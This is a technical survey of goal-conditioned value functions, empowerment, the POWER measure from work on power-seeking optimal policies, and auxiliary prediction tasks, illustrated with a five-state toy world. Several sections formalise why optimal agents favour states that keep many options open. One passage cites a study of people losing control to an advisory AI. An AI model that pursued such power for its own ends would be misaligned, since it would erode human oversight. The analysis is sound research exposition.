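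The first factor alone accounts for 95 per cent of the sum of squared entries, partly because it also absorbs the overall mean. But it ranks the states in the same order for every goal, so an agent at C could not use a critic with only this factor to decide whether to go left or right. If the goal is A, one factor gives a value of 0.942 at C and 0.925 at B, so the agent seems better off staying at C. Adding the second factor changes these values to 0.949 and 0.954, and the agent moves toward A. With the reward on arrival included, two factors give the best action in every state for all five goals, although some values are still wrong by 0.09. Schaul and colleagues found the same pattern in larger worlds, where policies became optimal well before the values were accurate.

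The weights are nearly equal here because the columns of the table are similar in size. In the occupancy table for the agent that always moves right, the column for the pit is much larger than the others and gets about 84 per cent of the weight. The pit then ranks highest on the first factor, even though every row of that table has the same total. The first factor can therefore differ greatly from an equally weighted average, and from POWER, for which the researcher chooses the distribution over rewards.

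The derivation also covers only the singular value decomposition of a complete table. Other factorizations can return mixtures of the same factors, because rotating the state and goal embeddings together leaves every dot product unchanged. Subtracting the mean from the table removes the guarantee about signs. The 2015 figure fits the derivation well, but that doesn't prove its first factor was an average over goals.

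### Finding the average in a trained network

A trained two-stream network gives a more direct way to compute the goal-agnostic component. The average of φ(s) · ψ(g) over goals is φ(s) · ψ̄, where ψ̄ is the average goal embedding, weighted by the goal prior. This holds for any goal prior and however the embeddings are rotated.

Most later networks don't have this form. *Bilinear value networks* (2022) argues that the dot product is too restrictive because it allows only linear relations between the state and goal embeddings, and notes that most algorithms for many goals therefore use a single network that takes the state and goal concatenated as input. It proposes keeping the dot product but letting the goal embedding also depend on the state. The average goal embedding then differs between states, so computing it requires running the network on a sample of goals for each state.

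Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGR*, revisit whether a goal embedding should depend on the state. They point out that an embedding of the goal alone is the same wherever the agent is, so it cannot indicate which parts of the goal still require action. For example, if the goal is for a robot to stand by a door with a cube on the table, the embedding doesn't change when the cube is already there. Their method starts with such an embedding and adjusts it to the current state.

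Lei and colleagues tested it on OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn to reach goals from recorded data. The adjustment improved success on all but one of the navigation tasks that give the agent its state as numbers instead of images. On tasks with objects and on puzzles, it sometimes matched the original embedding and sometimes did worse. Removing the part the method is named after, which directs attention to differences between state and goal, lowered success in navigation by less than four percentage points. They note that their theory compares upper bounds on complexity, so it does not prove that embeddings of the goal alone are worse.

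### Enough to predict value, too little to act

An embedding can contain everything needed to compute the value and still leave out what the agent needs to choose an action. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent on a line of integers. The value depends only on the distance to the goal, so an embedding that records the distance is enough to predict it exactly. But if the goal is one step away, the agent can't tell from this embedding whether to go left or right. The five-state world has the same ambiguity, since the goals A and P both score 0.9 from C but lie in opposite directions.

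An agent can normally resolve the ambiguity by comparing the values of neighbouring states for the actual goal. The ambiguity becomes a problem when a separate policy receives only the current state and a goal embedding learned with the value function. In HIQL, for example, a high-level policy proposes the embedding of a nearby subgoal, and a low-level policy acts on it.

Hyeon and colleagues define the missing information exactly. Let S be the state, G the goal, A the optimal action, V the optimal value and Z the embedding. An embedding is value-sufficient if I(V; G | S, Z) = 0, meaning that someone who knows the state and the embedding learns nothing more about the value from the goal itself. It is action-sufficient if I(A; G | S, Z) = 0, the same condition for the optimal action. For a value-sufficient embedding they prove that

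I(A; G | S, Z) = I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V)

The first term on the right is how much knowing the goal would reduce uncertainty about the action once the value is known. The second is how much of that reduction the embedding provides. For an agent at C that knows only that its goal scores 0.9, with A and P equally likely, the first term is one bit. If the embedding gives no information about the action beyond the value, the whole bit is missing.

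They tested the idea on a four-by-four grid in which an agent moves two cubes, computing the optimal values and actions exactly to avoid estimation error. Success depended much more on action sufficiency than on value sufficiency. An embedding that kept only the direction to the relevant objects worked well, although it lost the distances, while one that consisted of the exact value did badly.

The practical remedy is to train the goal embedding together with the low-level policy. Replacing the value-based embedding with this one raised the success rate from 16 to 41 per cent on an OGBench task with three cubes, from 1 to 28 per cent on a task with four cubes, and from 5 to 53 per cent on a cube task with images. The value function did not cause the earlier failures, since its estimates rose reliably along optimal paths to the goal. With two cubes, however, a simpler method without hierarchy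 reached 69 per cent, compared with 42 for the improved hierarchy, so the embedding is only one of several factors that affect success.

The result also limits what one can learn from a value-based embedding. A goal's embedding may accurately reflect how hard the goal is to reach but still be a poor guide to what the agent will do.

### Would a perfect goal embedding help?

*Dual Goal Representations* (2025) describes a goal by its temporal distance from every state, meaning the number of steps needed to reach it. In the five-state world, goal A becomes the list 0, 1, 2, 3, ∞, which is A's column in the table of values, expressed in steps. The list contains enough information for an optimal policy and leaves out details of the observations that don't affect reachability. In large worlds, a network has to estimate the distances.

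Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, asked how much such an agent would gain from perfect distances. In simulated mazes, they replaced the learned embedding with the exact distances from each goal to a fixed set of landmarks and changed nothing else. Six of nine comparisons showed no statistically clear difference. The exact distances did better in two and the learned embedding in one.

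They then damaged the distances in stages. Even noise that reversed the order of distant goals had no statistically clear effect on the task of steering a four-legged robot through a large maze. Finally, they replaced the distances with random numbers, fixed for each cell of the maze. The success rates were 32 per cent with the learned embedding, 30 with the exact distances and 32 with the random numbers.

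The random numbers contain no information about distance, but they identify the goal's cell. In Hyeon and colleagues' terms, they therefore lose very little of what the agent needs to choose an action, and the network can learn during training how to reach each cell. The two studies are consistent on this point, though Hyeon and colleagues worked mainly with cubes and Sakib and colleagues only with navigation.

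Success was about 40 percentage points higher when the same random numbers described the agent's current cell than when they described the goal's. Adding sine and cosine waves of the agent's coordinates to its observations, which requires no map, raised the success rate from 32 to 84 per cent. With these waves and no goal embedding, the rate was 71 per cent, so the learned goal embedding still contributed about 13 points. Sakib and colleagues don't know exactly why the additions help, and the benefit did not extend to tasks with objects or to the simplest mazes.

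The experiment gives little support to the idea that the state side matters because it is where a network represents how good a place is in general. In a maze where every path works in both directions, a cell's exact distances to the landmarks show how central it is, which is close to its goal-agnostic component. Yet the exact distances helped least of all the codes that Sakib and colleagues tried on the state side. Random numbers, which contain no such information, scored about 7 points higher, though the difference was within the margin of error. The agents seem to have needed a clearer signal of where they were, since the exact distances change only slightly from one cell to the next.

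## Measuring power without naming a goal, from 2005

The work on value functions for many goals produced a goal-agnostic component as a by-product. Other researchers tried to measure power directly. One approach, from 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses, without using rewards. Another, from 2019, averages the best achievable value over many rewards. In the five-state world, the 2019 measure equals the row average, which can also be calculated from the 2005 measure.

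### Control in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a quantity that any animal or robot could use to tell which situations are better, without reference to a task. Sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person, each by widening the choice of things to do. Counting the available actions would be a crude measure of that choice, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have several. Their companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, describes an agent that has no control because all of its hundred actions lead to the same perceived result.

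They therefore treated acting as sending a message. The agent chooses a sequence of n actions, and the world transmits it, perhaps with errors, to the agent's own sensors n steps later. The mutual information I(A; S′) between the actions A and the later sensor reading S′ is the amount by which seeing S′ reduces uncertainty about A. It depends on how often the agent chooses each sequence, and empowerment is the highest value it can have:

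Eₙ(s) = max I(A; S′), starting from s

The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. It describes what the agent could do from s, regardless of what it actually does.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, show what the formula becomes in a world without chance. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Without chance nothing remains, so only the uncertainty about the result counts. It is greatest when the agent makes all k reachable results equally likely, which gives

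Eₙ(s) = log₂ k

An agent has 0 bits of power if all its actions lead to the same result, 1 bit if it can reliably choose between two results, and 2 bits if it can reliably choose among four. Noise lowers the figure. If each of two actions produces the other's result one time in ten, the agent has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

For the five-state world, the values in bits are as follows.

| From state | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 or more steps |
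|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 |
| B | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| C | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| D | 1.58 | 2 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a two-step horizon, empowerment ranks the states in the same order as their row averages in the table of goal values. With a horizon of four or more steps, all the states tie, because empowerment ignores how quickly the agent reaches a state within the horizon.

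Empowerment also depends on what the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an endless grid, where it can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. When they added a box that the agent could sense and push, empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the box's final position counted as part of the outcome. When the agent could not sense the box, empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere. Someone therefore has to decide which parts of the world count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a matrix that selects which components of the future state the agent tries to control.

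Klyubin and colleagues also compared empowerment with ease of travel in a maze of 100 cells. A cell's ten-step empowerment was roughly anti-correlated with its average distance to the other cells, so central cells tended to have more empowerment. Adding a predator to the maze would affect empowerment but not average distance, because a dead agent's actions all have the same effect, which makes its empowerment zero.

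Salge and colleagues hypothesised from such observations that seeking empowerment produces behaviour useful for a range of goals. They also acknowledged that an agent that maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state where empowerment is low. For example, it will not seek out the pit, even if the goal is to be there.

### From average value to POWER

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from a philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It represents a goal as a reward function R, which assigns a reward to every state, and the range of goals as a probability distribution over reward functions. The optimal value V*(s) for a given R is the highest return any policy can achieve from state s. The average optimal value is the mean of V*(s) over that distribution.

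Turner and colleagues saw two defects in this average as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which the agent has no control. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, since the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ). They corrected both:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the present reward. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore the best achievable weighted average of rewards from the next step onward, with earlier steps weighted more. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

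Three small cases show how it works. In each, the states' rewards are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

- At a dead end, the agent stays where it is for ever. It gets the average reward of one state, 1/2.
- With a free choice of two, the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there. It picks the better one, and the expected maximum of two such rewards is 2/3.
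- With one restricted alternative, the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state, but it must come straight back. If the second state is better, the best it can do is alternate.

In the restricted case, the agent gets the better of the two rewards at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, for an average of 2/3. At steps 2, 4, 6 and so on it is always in the original state, for an average of 1/2. The odd steps have a total weight of 1/(1 + γ) and the even steps γ/(1 + γ), so

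POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

| Case | Average optimal value, γ = 0.9 | Average optimal value, γ = 0.99 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 5 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One restricted alternative | 5.79 | 58.3 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
| Free choice of two | 6.5 | 66.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At a given γ, the corrections don't change the order of these states, because every state has the same expected reward. They can change the order when the rewards favour some states. If A is always the only rewarded state in the five-state world, average optimal value is 10 at A and 9 at B, but POWER is 1 at both, because from either state the agent can be at A from the next step on.

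### When POWER equals the row average

Goal A's column in the table of goal values has the same tie. The match extends to the whole table under three conditions: the reward is 1 at one randomly drawn goal and 0 elsewhere, moves are deterministic, and the agent can stay in any state. The best policy is then to take a shortest path to the goal, d steps away, and stay there.

1. If d is at least 1, the optimal value is γᵈ + γᵈ⁺¹ + …, or γᵈ/(1 − γ). The present reward is 0. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives γᵈ⁻¹.
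2. If the agent is already at the goal, the optimal value is 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the present reward of 1 leaves γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives 1.
3. If the agent can't reach the goal, the result is 0.

These are the entries V(s,g) in the table, so POWER is their average over goals. With equal weights, it equals the row average in every state, from 0.200 in the pit to 0.960 at C. Unequal weights give the corresponding weighted average. So the goal-agnostic component of an exact goal-reaching value function is a formal measure of power, at least in worlds like this.

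Turner and colleagues prove a general limit that helps explain these numbers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. At γ = 0.9, neighbouring cells can therefore differ by at most 0.1, and the largest gap here is 0.054. The drop from D to the pit is far larger, which is possible only because the agent can't return.

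Under the same conditions, with equally weighted goals, empowerment determines POWER. Let kₙ be the number of states the agent can reach in n steps, which is 2 to the power Eₙ(s) if it senses its state, and let N be the number of states in the world. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/N × (k₁ + γk₂ + γ²k₃ + …)

A goal d steps away is included in k_d and every later count, so it contributes (1 − γ)(γᵈ⁻¹ + γᵈ + …) = γᵈ⁻¹, as required. From C the agent can reach three states in one step and all five in two or more, so the formula gives 0.1 × (3 + 5 × 9)/5 = 0.96. POWER here is a discounted average of the counts over all horizons, and empowerment at each horizon is the logarithm of that horizon's count.

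In their review of earlier work, Turner and colleagues make the connection with goal-conditioned value functions, writing that the regularities learned by Schaul and colleagues suggest that "some states are valuable for many different reward functions (*i.e.* powerful)". The proof above confirms this for the average over goals. But not every regularity concerns power. Foster and Dayan's fragments, for instance, can cancel out when values are averaged over goals.

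### Where the equality fails

The conditions matter because the values in the table count the reward for reaching a goal only once. If the agent receives 1 for every step at the goal, as in Blier and colleagues, the definition of POWER needs no conditions on how the agent moves. POWER at s is then (1 − γ)/γ times the difference between the average optimal value of s over goals and the probability that s is the goal.

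Unlike POWER, a score that counts only the first arrival doesn't depend on whether the agent can stay at its goal. In the restricted case above, the agent can reach the second state in one step, so the arrival score is 1, the same as with a free choice. POWER gives this goal only 1/(1 + γ), or 0.526 at γ = 0.9, because the agent can be there only every other step. An average of arrival scores would be the same in both situations.

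When arrival times are random, the score mixes reliability with speed. If the agent can stay at a goal once it arrives, the goal contributes the average of γᵀ⁻¹, where T is the arrival time, which is infinite if the agent never arrives. At γ = 0.9, an even chance of arriving at the next step or never arriving scores 0.5, about the same as certain arrival after seven or eight steps. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) treats reliability and speed separately. Its method first maximises the probability of completing a task without breaking a constraint, then chooses the fastest of the equally reliable actions.

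The condition that matters most is that only one state has a reward, because dropping it can reverse which of two starting points has more POWER. For example, let γ = 0.9. From X, the agent moves directly into one of two rooms and stays there. From Y, it has to walk through five corridor cells before choosing among three rooms. If the reward is 1 in a single random state, POWER is proportional to 2 at X and 2.18 at Y. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 0.667 at X and 0.648 at Y.

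When there is a single goal, each extra room adds the same amount because it might be the goal. But with uniform rewards, adding a third room only raises the expected best reward from 2/3 to 3/4, which is too little to make up for the walk. An average over goal states can therefore equal POWER for one distribution of rewards but rank states incorrectly for another.

### The average of the best and the best for the average

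POWER finds the best policy for each reward and then averages the results. Averaging the rewards first and then finding the best policy gives a very different quantity. In the five-state world with equally likely goals, the average reward is 0.2 in every state, so an agent that maximises it does equally well from C and from the pit.

In general, the average of the best values is at least as high as the best value for the average reward:

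average over R of [max over π of V(s)] ≥ max over π of [average over R of V(s)]

Here V(s) is the value of policy π under reward R. On the left, the agent knows the reward before it chooses a policy. On the right, it must choose one policy for all rewards. At C, the two sides are 0.96 and 0.2, measured as reward per step after the present one, so knowing the goal adds 0.76. In the pit, both sides are 0.2 because the agent has no choices, so knowing the goal doesn't help.

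The right-hand side can differ between states. If the four cells are equally likely goals and the pit is not a goal, the right-hand side is lower in the pit, but it is the same in all four cells because an agent can stay out of the pit from any of them. It therefore doesn't rank B or C above the other cells, although an agent that will learn its goal at the next step would do best to wait in one of those two.

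A trained agent can end up anywhere between the two sides. Turner and colleagues define a version of POWER for imperfect agents, which replaces the best policy for each reward with the policy the agent would use. An agent that ignores the reward and acts at random averages only 1/2 when rewards are drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In their example with five possible end states, an agent that knows how to reach three averages 3/4, and one that can reach all five averages 5/6.

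The ranking of states can change as the agent learns. In the same example, turning left leads to two end states that are both easy to reach. Turning right leads to three, but two of these require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. For a perfect agent, turning right is worth 3/4 and turning left 2/3, but for an agent that hasn't found the rare actions, turning right is worth only 1/2. If a critic evaluates its current actor, the ranking of states by the critic's average over goals can change in the same way.

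### Two ways to measure one set

Empowerment and POWER can both be calculated from the futures open to an agent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), a study of how people might lose control to an AI that only gives advice, describes the relation geometrically. A policy produces a list of occupancies, one for each state and action, expressed here as shares of the total. The lists for all the policies that the agent could follow from a state form a convex set. In the pit, this set is a single point if all actions there are the same.

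For a given reward, the optimal value measures how far this set extends in the direction of that reward. Mathematicians call this distance, as a function of direction, the support function. Apart from the two corrections, POWER is the average of the support function over the distribution of rewards, so Oberman calls POWER a "prior-averaged support function". He treats empowerment as another way of reducing the set to a number.

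One can also compare the sets without such a number. If one state's set contains another's, the first state is at least as good for every possible reward, and any measure that grows with the set gives it at least as high a value. Oberman prefers to start from this comparison because it doesn't require a distribution over rewards, which he regards as the weak point of arguments based on POWER. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the distribution, since one that rewards only a dead end gives the dead end the highest POWER.

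But without a distribution, the comparison often can't rank two states. In the five-state world, counting from the next step, it ranks B at least as high as A, and D at least as high as the pit. It leaves all other pairs undecided. Even C doesn't rank above the pit, because an agent that wants to be in the pit is better off already being there.

Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, an October paper, describe empowerment as the radius of the same kind of set, using occupancies of states alone. They change the 2005 definition in two ways. The agent chooses among skills, which are policies that can react to what happens, instead of fixing its actions in advance. It observes the future at a random time, with a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at each step, instead of after exactly n steps. They then prove that

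E(s) = min over q of [max over p of KL(p‖q)]

Here p is any occupancy distribution the agent can produce from s, and q is any distribution over states. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data from p can be distinguished from data from q. The centre is the q with the smallest divergence from its farthest reachable p, and empowerment is that divergence, the radius. For example, if the agent can produce any of k outcomes with certainty, the centre gives each a probability of 1/k, and the radius is log k, as before.

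This gives a precise meaning to the earlier observation that empowerment is high in central places, which need not be in the middle of the map. In one of their grids, a key at the end of a hallway opens extra areas. An agent that seeks high empowerment first fetches the key, then goes to the middle of the room, because it can reach fewer futures from there without the key.

### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

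Turner and colleagues object that empowerment at a fixed horizon can depend on irrelevant details of timing. For example, an agent might start in a lobby with four side rooms and have to return to the lobby after each visit. Its empowerment in the lobby is 2 bits for an odd number of steps and 0 for an even number, so it doesn't converge as the horizon grows. POWER combines all the steps, and its value in the lobby is 0.66 with uniform rewards and γ = 0.9.

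Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment can miss choices made along the way. Suppose an agent passes through one of two halls and then remains in one of two rooms. In one building, each hall leads to a single, different room. In the other, both halls lead to both rooms. In either building, the agent has two possible positions after any number of steps, so empowerment is always 1 bit. But only the second building lets the agent choose the better hall and then, independently, the better room. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 0.5, POWER is 0.617 in the first building and 0.667 in the second. Turner and colleagues concede that one could repair empowerment, perhaps by measuring control over whole trajectories instead of final states.

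Ji and colleagues show that empowerment and POWER can still disagree after their changes to empowerment, but that high empowerment guarantees some POWER when each state's reward is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. For each draw of rewards, they take the highest average reward that any of the agent's skills achieves. If there are finitely many states, the mean of this value over all draws is at least about half the information the skills provide about the future, measured in natural units (one bit is 0.69 of these). If the skills include an optimal policy for every reward, this mean is POWER for this reward distribution, multiplied by γ. In their tests, the guarantee was tightest when the agent had strong control over a few distinct regions.

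A lower bound does not guarantee that empowerment and POWER rank states in the same order. Suppose rewards are uniformly distributed and an agent can reach one of two junctions. At the first, it can reliably enter either of two rooms and stay there. At the second, it can choose among three rooms, but it reaches the chosen room only 85 per cent of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two at random. Empowerment is higher at the reliable junction, at 1 bit compared with 0.83, but POWER is lower, at 0.667 compared with 0.694. Errors reduce the information that actions carry, but the third room raises the average reward by more than the errors lower it. Ji and colleagues illustrate the same reversal with normally distributed rewards. They also prove that empowerment can be very large and yet provide almost no benefit if the rewards vary mainly between states that the agent can't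 control.

Ji and colleagues prove that in continuous worlds, empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit for smooth rewards stays arbitrarily small. Suppose a robot arm can reliably move its tip to any of a thousand positions within a millimetre and can distinguish them all. It has about ten bits of empowerment, but if the reward changes only slightly over a millimetre, all the positions are worth nearly the same.

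An average over goals can have the same problem. If each of the thousand positions is a separate goal and the score requires an exact match, a working arm averages close to 1 and a jammed arm averages 0.001. If anything within a centimetre counts as success, both arms score 1. So how exactly the goals specify a state can affect whether the shared part of a goal-conditioned value function reflects useful power.

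## Many predictions in one shared network, from 2011

POWER averages the best achievable value over many reward functions. An agent can also learn values for many reward functions at once, including many drawn from its own sensors. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) did this on a mobile robot to represent knowledge, with separate weights for each value function. From 2016, researchers trained such predictions inside one shared network, where learning these predictions can change the features the agent uses to act.

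### A value function for any signal

Sutton and colleagues define a general value function by four choices:

- a policy, which need not be the one the robot is following
- a signal r(s), such as a sensor reading, in place of the reward
- a termination rule γ(s), the probability that the sum continues after the robot arrives in s
- a final signal z(s), which counts once, when the sum stops

The prediction is the expected value of

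r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_T) + z(s_T)

where T is the step at which the sum stops. An ordinary value function uses the task's reward, a constant γ and no final signal. Termination here is only part of the definition, and the robot itself carries on. For example, to predict the time to a collision, they chose the policy of always driving forward, a signal of 1 at every step, and a rule that stops the sum when the front proximity sensor passes a threshold. This has the same form as the remaining lifetimes in the world where the pit ends the episode.

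Each prediction comes from a small learner that the paper calls a demon. A prediction demon is given a policy, while a control demon learns the policy that maximises its own signal. The robot can follow only one policy at a time, so the demons learn off-policy, from actions taken under a different policy. A demon can learn from any stretch of experience in which the robot happens to act as the demon's policy might have.

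In one experiment, the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps while eight control demons each learned to maximise a different sensor. All eight learned nearly optimal policies. A single demon that controlled the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so training eight demons one after another would have taken about 200,000 steps, twice as many. In another experiment, a demon learned from 8.5 hours of random driving to turn the robot around and drive to a light.

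Sutton and colleagues write that they ran thousands of demons in real time, but the experiments they report use between one and eight. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (2011) demonstrates thousands of simultaneous predictions on a physical robot. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012), White, Modayil and Sutton point out that this earlier work learned about only one policy at a time.

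The demons shared a set of features computed from the sensors by a fixed rule. One demon's learning can affect another's, because a demon's definition can refer to another demon's policy or predictions, but no demon's learning changed the features. Averaging the values of the eight control demons, with the eight sensors as the goals, would give a goal-agnostic component. Because the features were fixed, though, there was no learned representation for that component to shape.

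### Extra predictions that shape the features

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, let the extra predictions train the features too. Their agent, UNREAL, is an actor-critic whose network turns images into features. Three auxiliary tasks, meaning extra learning problems that serve to improve the features, train parts of the same network:

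- **Pixel control.** The agent divides the middle of the image into a 20-by-20 grid and learns, for each of the 400 patches, the action values of a policy that changes its pixels as much as possible.
- **Reward prediction.** From three successive frames, the network predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half the training examples lead to a reward, however rare rewards are in the game.
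- **Value replay.** The critic trains again on recent experience.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on the main task and all these other tasks. The agent never acts on the 400 pixel policies, so they can affect its behaviour only through the shared features.

On 13 levels of Labyrinth, a three-dimensional game, UNREAL averaged 87 per cent of an expert human's score, compared with 54 per cent for the same agent without the extra tasks. UNREAL reached that agent's best performance about ten times faster. On 57 Atari games it averaged 880 per cent of the human score, but the median was 250 per cent, so a few games with very high scores raised the average a lot. These figures come from the best three runs in a search over training settings.

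Jaderberg and colleagues also compared auxiliary tasks on three navigation levels. Learning to control pixel changes worked better than predicting the next change, which worked better than reconstructing the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but led to lower final scores than using no auxiliary task. They suspected that reconstruction put too much weight on irrelevant parts of the image.

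The signals can also come from the network itself. In a preliminary test on one level, the agent improved when it learned to maximise the activity of its own hidden units. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) instead uses general value functions with randomly generated signals. On Atari and DeepMind Lab, an agent using features trained only on these predictions played better than a standard agent that learned everything from the game's reward. Adding random predictions to the main task also worked better than adding pixel control. The random signals stayed fixed, and the paper leaves the problem of learning which predictions to make to future work.

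### What many random signals have in common

Although random signals have no purpose in common, predicting them produces useful features because all the predictions depend on the same transitions between states.

Suppose a network computes k features φ(s), and each prediction is a weighted sum of them, φ(s)·wᵢ. All the predictions concern one fixed policy.

1. Put the signals in the columns of a table R. The correct predictions are then the columns of MR, where M is the successor matrix, the table of occupancies under that policy.
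2. With k features, the network can represent only k independent patterns over states. The features that minimise the total squared error span the first k state factors of the singular value decomposition of MR.
3. Those factors depend on MRRᵀMᵀ. If the signals are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance in every state, then with many signals RRᵀ is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. What remains is MMᵀ, so the best features are the leading directions of M, whatever the individual signals were.

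In *Proto-Value Networks*, Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) prove a version of this for the successor measure. In *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2021) analyze the learning process instead. They freeze the weights wᵢ at random values and let the number of signals grow. Each feature then settles at Mz, where z is a random signal. This makes each feature a random mixture of patterns, but M stretches its leading directions most, so these tend to dominate.

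The learned features also depend on the training method. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares features trained on complete returns with the leading singular directions of M, and those trained by temporal differences with the leading invariant subspaces of M. An invariant subspace is a set of patterns that M maps into itself, such as all combinations of a few eigenvectors. The two descriptions agree if the policy is as likely to go from s to s′ as from s′ to s.

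These results describe idealised networks. Lyle and colleagues studied a related set-up, with many predictions of the same reward, in a small four-room world, and found different behaviour when the weights were free to change. A feature first came to resemble a smooth pattern across the rooms, then turned into one that alternated sharply between neighbouring cells.

### A constant feature or a survival feature

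If episodes never end, every row of M has the same sum, so M's leading eigenvector is constant, as it was on the ring of 20 cells. If transitions are also symmetric, the leading singular direction is constant too. Without symmetry, that direction may not be constant, as with the agent that always moves right, where the pit ranked highest on the first factor.

Lyle and colleagues assume that episodes never end, but the same algebra also applies when they do. Suppose the agent in the four cells tries to move left, stay or move right with equal probability, and a wall at A keeps it in place if it tries to go further left. At γ = 0.9, we can compare a world where a second wall closes off the pit with one where entering the pit ends the episode.

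| Cell | Leading pattern, pit closed off | Leading pattern, pit open | Row total, pit open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 8.41 |
| B | 1 | 0.88 | 7.87 |
| C | 1 | 0.65 | 6.63 |
| D | 1 | 0.35 | 4.27 |

Each pattern is scaled to be 1 at A. With the pit open, the leading pattern gives the relative chance of surviving for a long time. After many steps, an agent that started at A is nearly three times as likely to still be in the cells as one that started at D. The row totals, which are discounted remaining lifetimes, rank the cells in the same order. Some researchers deliberately train networks on this kind of information. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists predicting whether an episode will end as an auxiliary task.

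A leading feature is not necessarily a goal-agnostic component. If the signals are positive as often as negative, the predictions average to zero in every state, even when a survival feature dominates the network, because half the predictions use that feature with a plus sign and half with a minus sign. Farebrother and colleagues instead use signals that are 1 in some states and 0 in the rest. If each state has a probability p of giving a 1, the average prediction is p times the row total. The row total is the same in every state if episodes never end, and measures survival if they do.

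### When each signal has its own best policy

With control demons or pixel control, each signal has its own optimal policy and therefore its own successor matrix, so the correct predictions no longer have the form MR with a single M. The argument about leading directions therefore fails.

The average over signals also depends on whether the policy is fixed or chosen for each signal. Suppose each state's signal is an independent random number between −1 and 1. Under a fixed policy, the average value is zero everywhere. If the agent can pick the best policy for each signal, the average becomes average optimal value, the basis of POWER, which is still zero at a dead end but positive where the agent has a choice. Representing how much choice a state offers could therefore help a shared network predict these optimal values, but not the values of a single policy.

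Adding a few more policies is not enough. Lyle and colleagues show that when many predictions cover a fixed set of policies, the features evolve as if there were only the average policy, unless the weights for different policies start in separate subspaces. Their theorem does not cover policies that adapt to their signals.

In UNREAL, each pixel-control goal is to change one patch of the screen, which is an unusual goal prior. A state's average value across patches is high if the agent can cause a lot of visual change, but also if the change happens regardless of what the agent does. Many walls and floors in Labyrinth shimmer, so a shimmering room would have a high average value even if the agent had no control over it. A shared component learned from pixel control could therefore measure power, visual noise or both.

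### Which predictions help

Farebrother and colleagues tested the choice of policy directly. They trained networks on recorded Atari play without using the games' rewards, froze the features, and had a simple linear learner play the games using those features. Predictions about an agent that acts at random gave much better features than predictions about the best policy for each signal, which are the ones connected to power. They attribute the difference to the instability of learning optimal values from recorded data.

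Rafiee (2022), in *What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning*, reports that auxiliary predictions about greedy policies, which always take the action with the highest estimated value, tend to help more than predictions about the main task's own policy. Rafiee studied auxiliary tasks that support learning on a main task, while Farebrother and colleagues trained the features beforehand and kept them fixed. The two results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but they leave open which kind of policy is best.

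Adding signals helped only up to a point, which was ten or fewer for the smallest networks that Farebrother and colleagues tried and 50 to 100 for the largest. The signals also have to give similar images similar labels. Random neural networks do this to some extent and worked well, whereas a hash function, which can give nearly identical images unrelated labels, worked poorly. With 100 signals, the linear learner matched DQN, a standard deep learning agent, on many of 46 games after 3.75 million steps of play, compared with DQN's 50 million.

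Extra signals can also prevent the features from collapsing. Lyle and colleagues show that if the reward is always zero, repeatedly predicting it shrinks the features toward zero, but random signals keep them apart. Their agent with random signals did especially well on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, though its learning was unstable on Seaquest. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) reports a similar effect in a world whose images contain zero to eight objects. A network that only predicted its own next features gave every image almost the same code. When it also predicted a reward of 1 for one particular count, it formed nine clusters, one for each count, although the reward had only two values.

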